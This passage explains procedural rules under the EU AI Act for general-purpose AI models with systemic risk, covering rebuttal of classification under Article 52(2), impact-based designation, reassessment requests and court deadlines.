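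A provider that makes this argument unsuccessfully gains no time. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the Commission considers how far the training computation exceeds the threshold and other factors that affect capabilities. If it rejects the argument, it treats the model as having been in the class since it met the legal conditions.

A provider whose model the Commission designates only for its impact does not have the right in Article 52(2), because the model does not meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The older model's provider could comment before the decision, under the general right to be heard. It could also ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons, and at the earliest six months after the designation. The deadline for going to court passes after about two months, so a provider that waits for the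 reassessment will usually be too late to have the original decision annulled.
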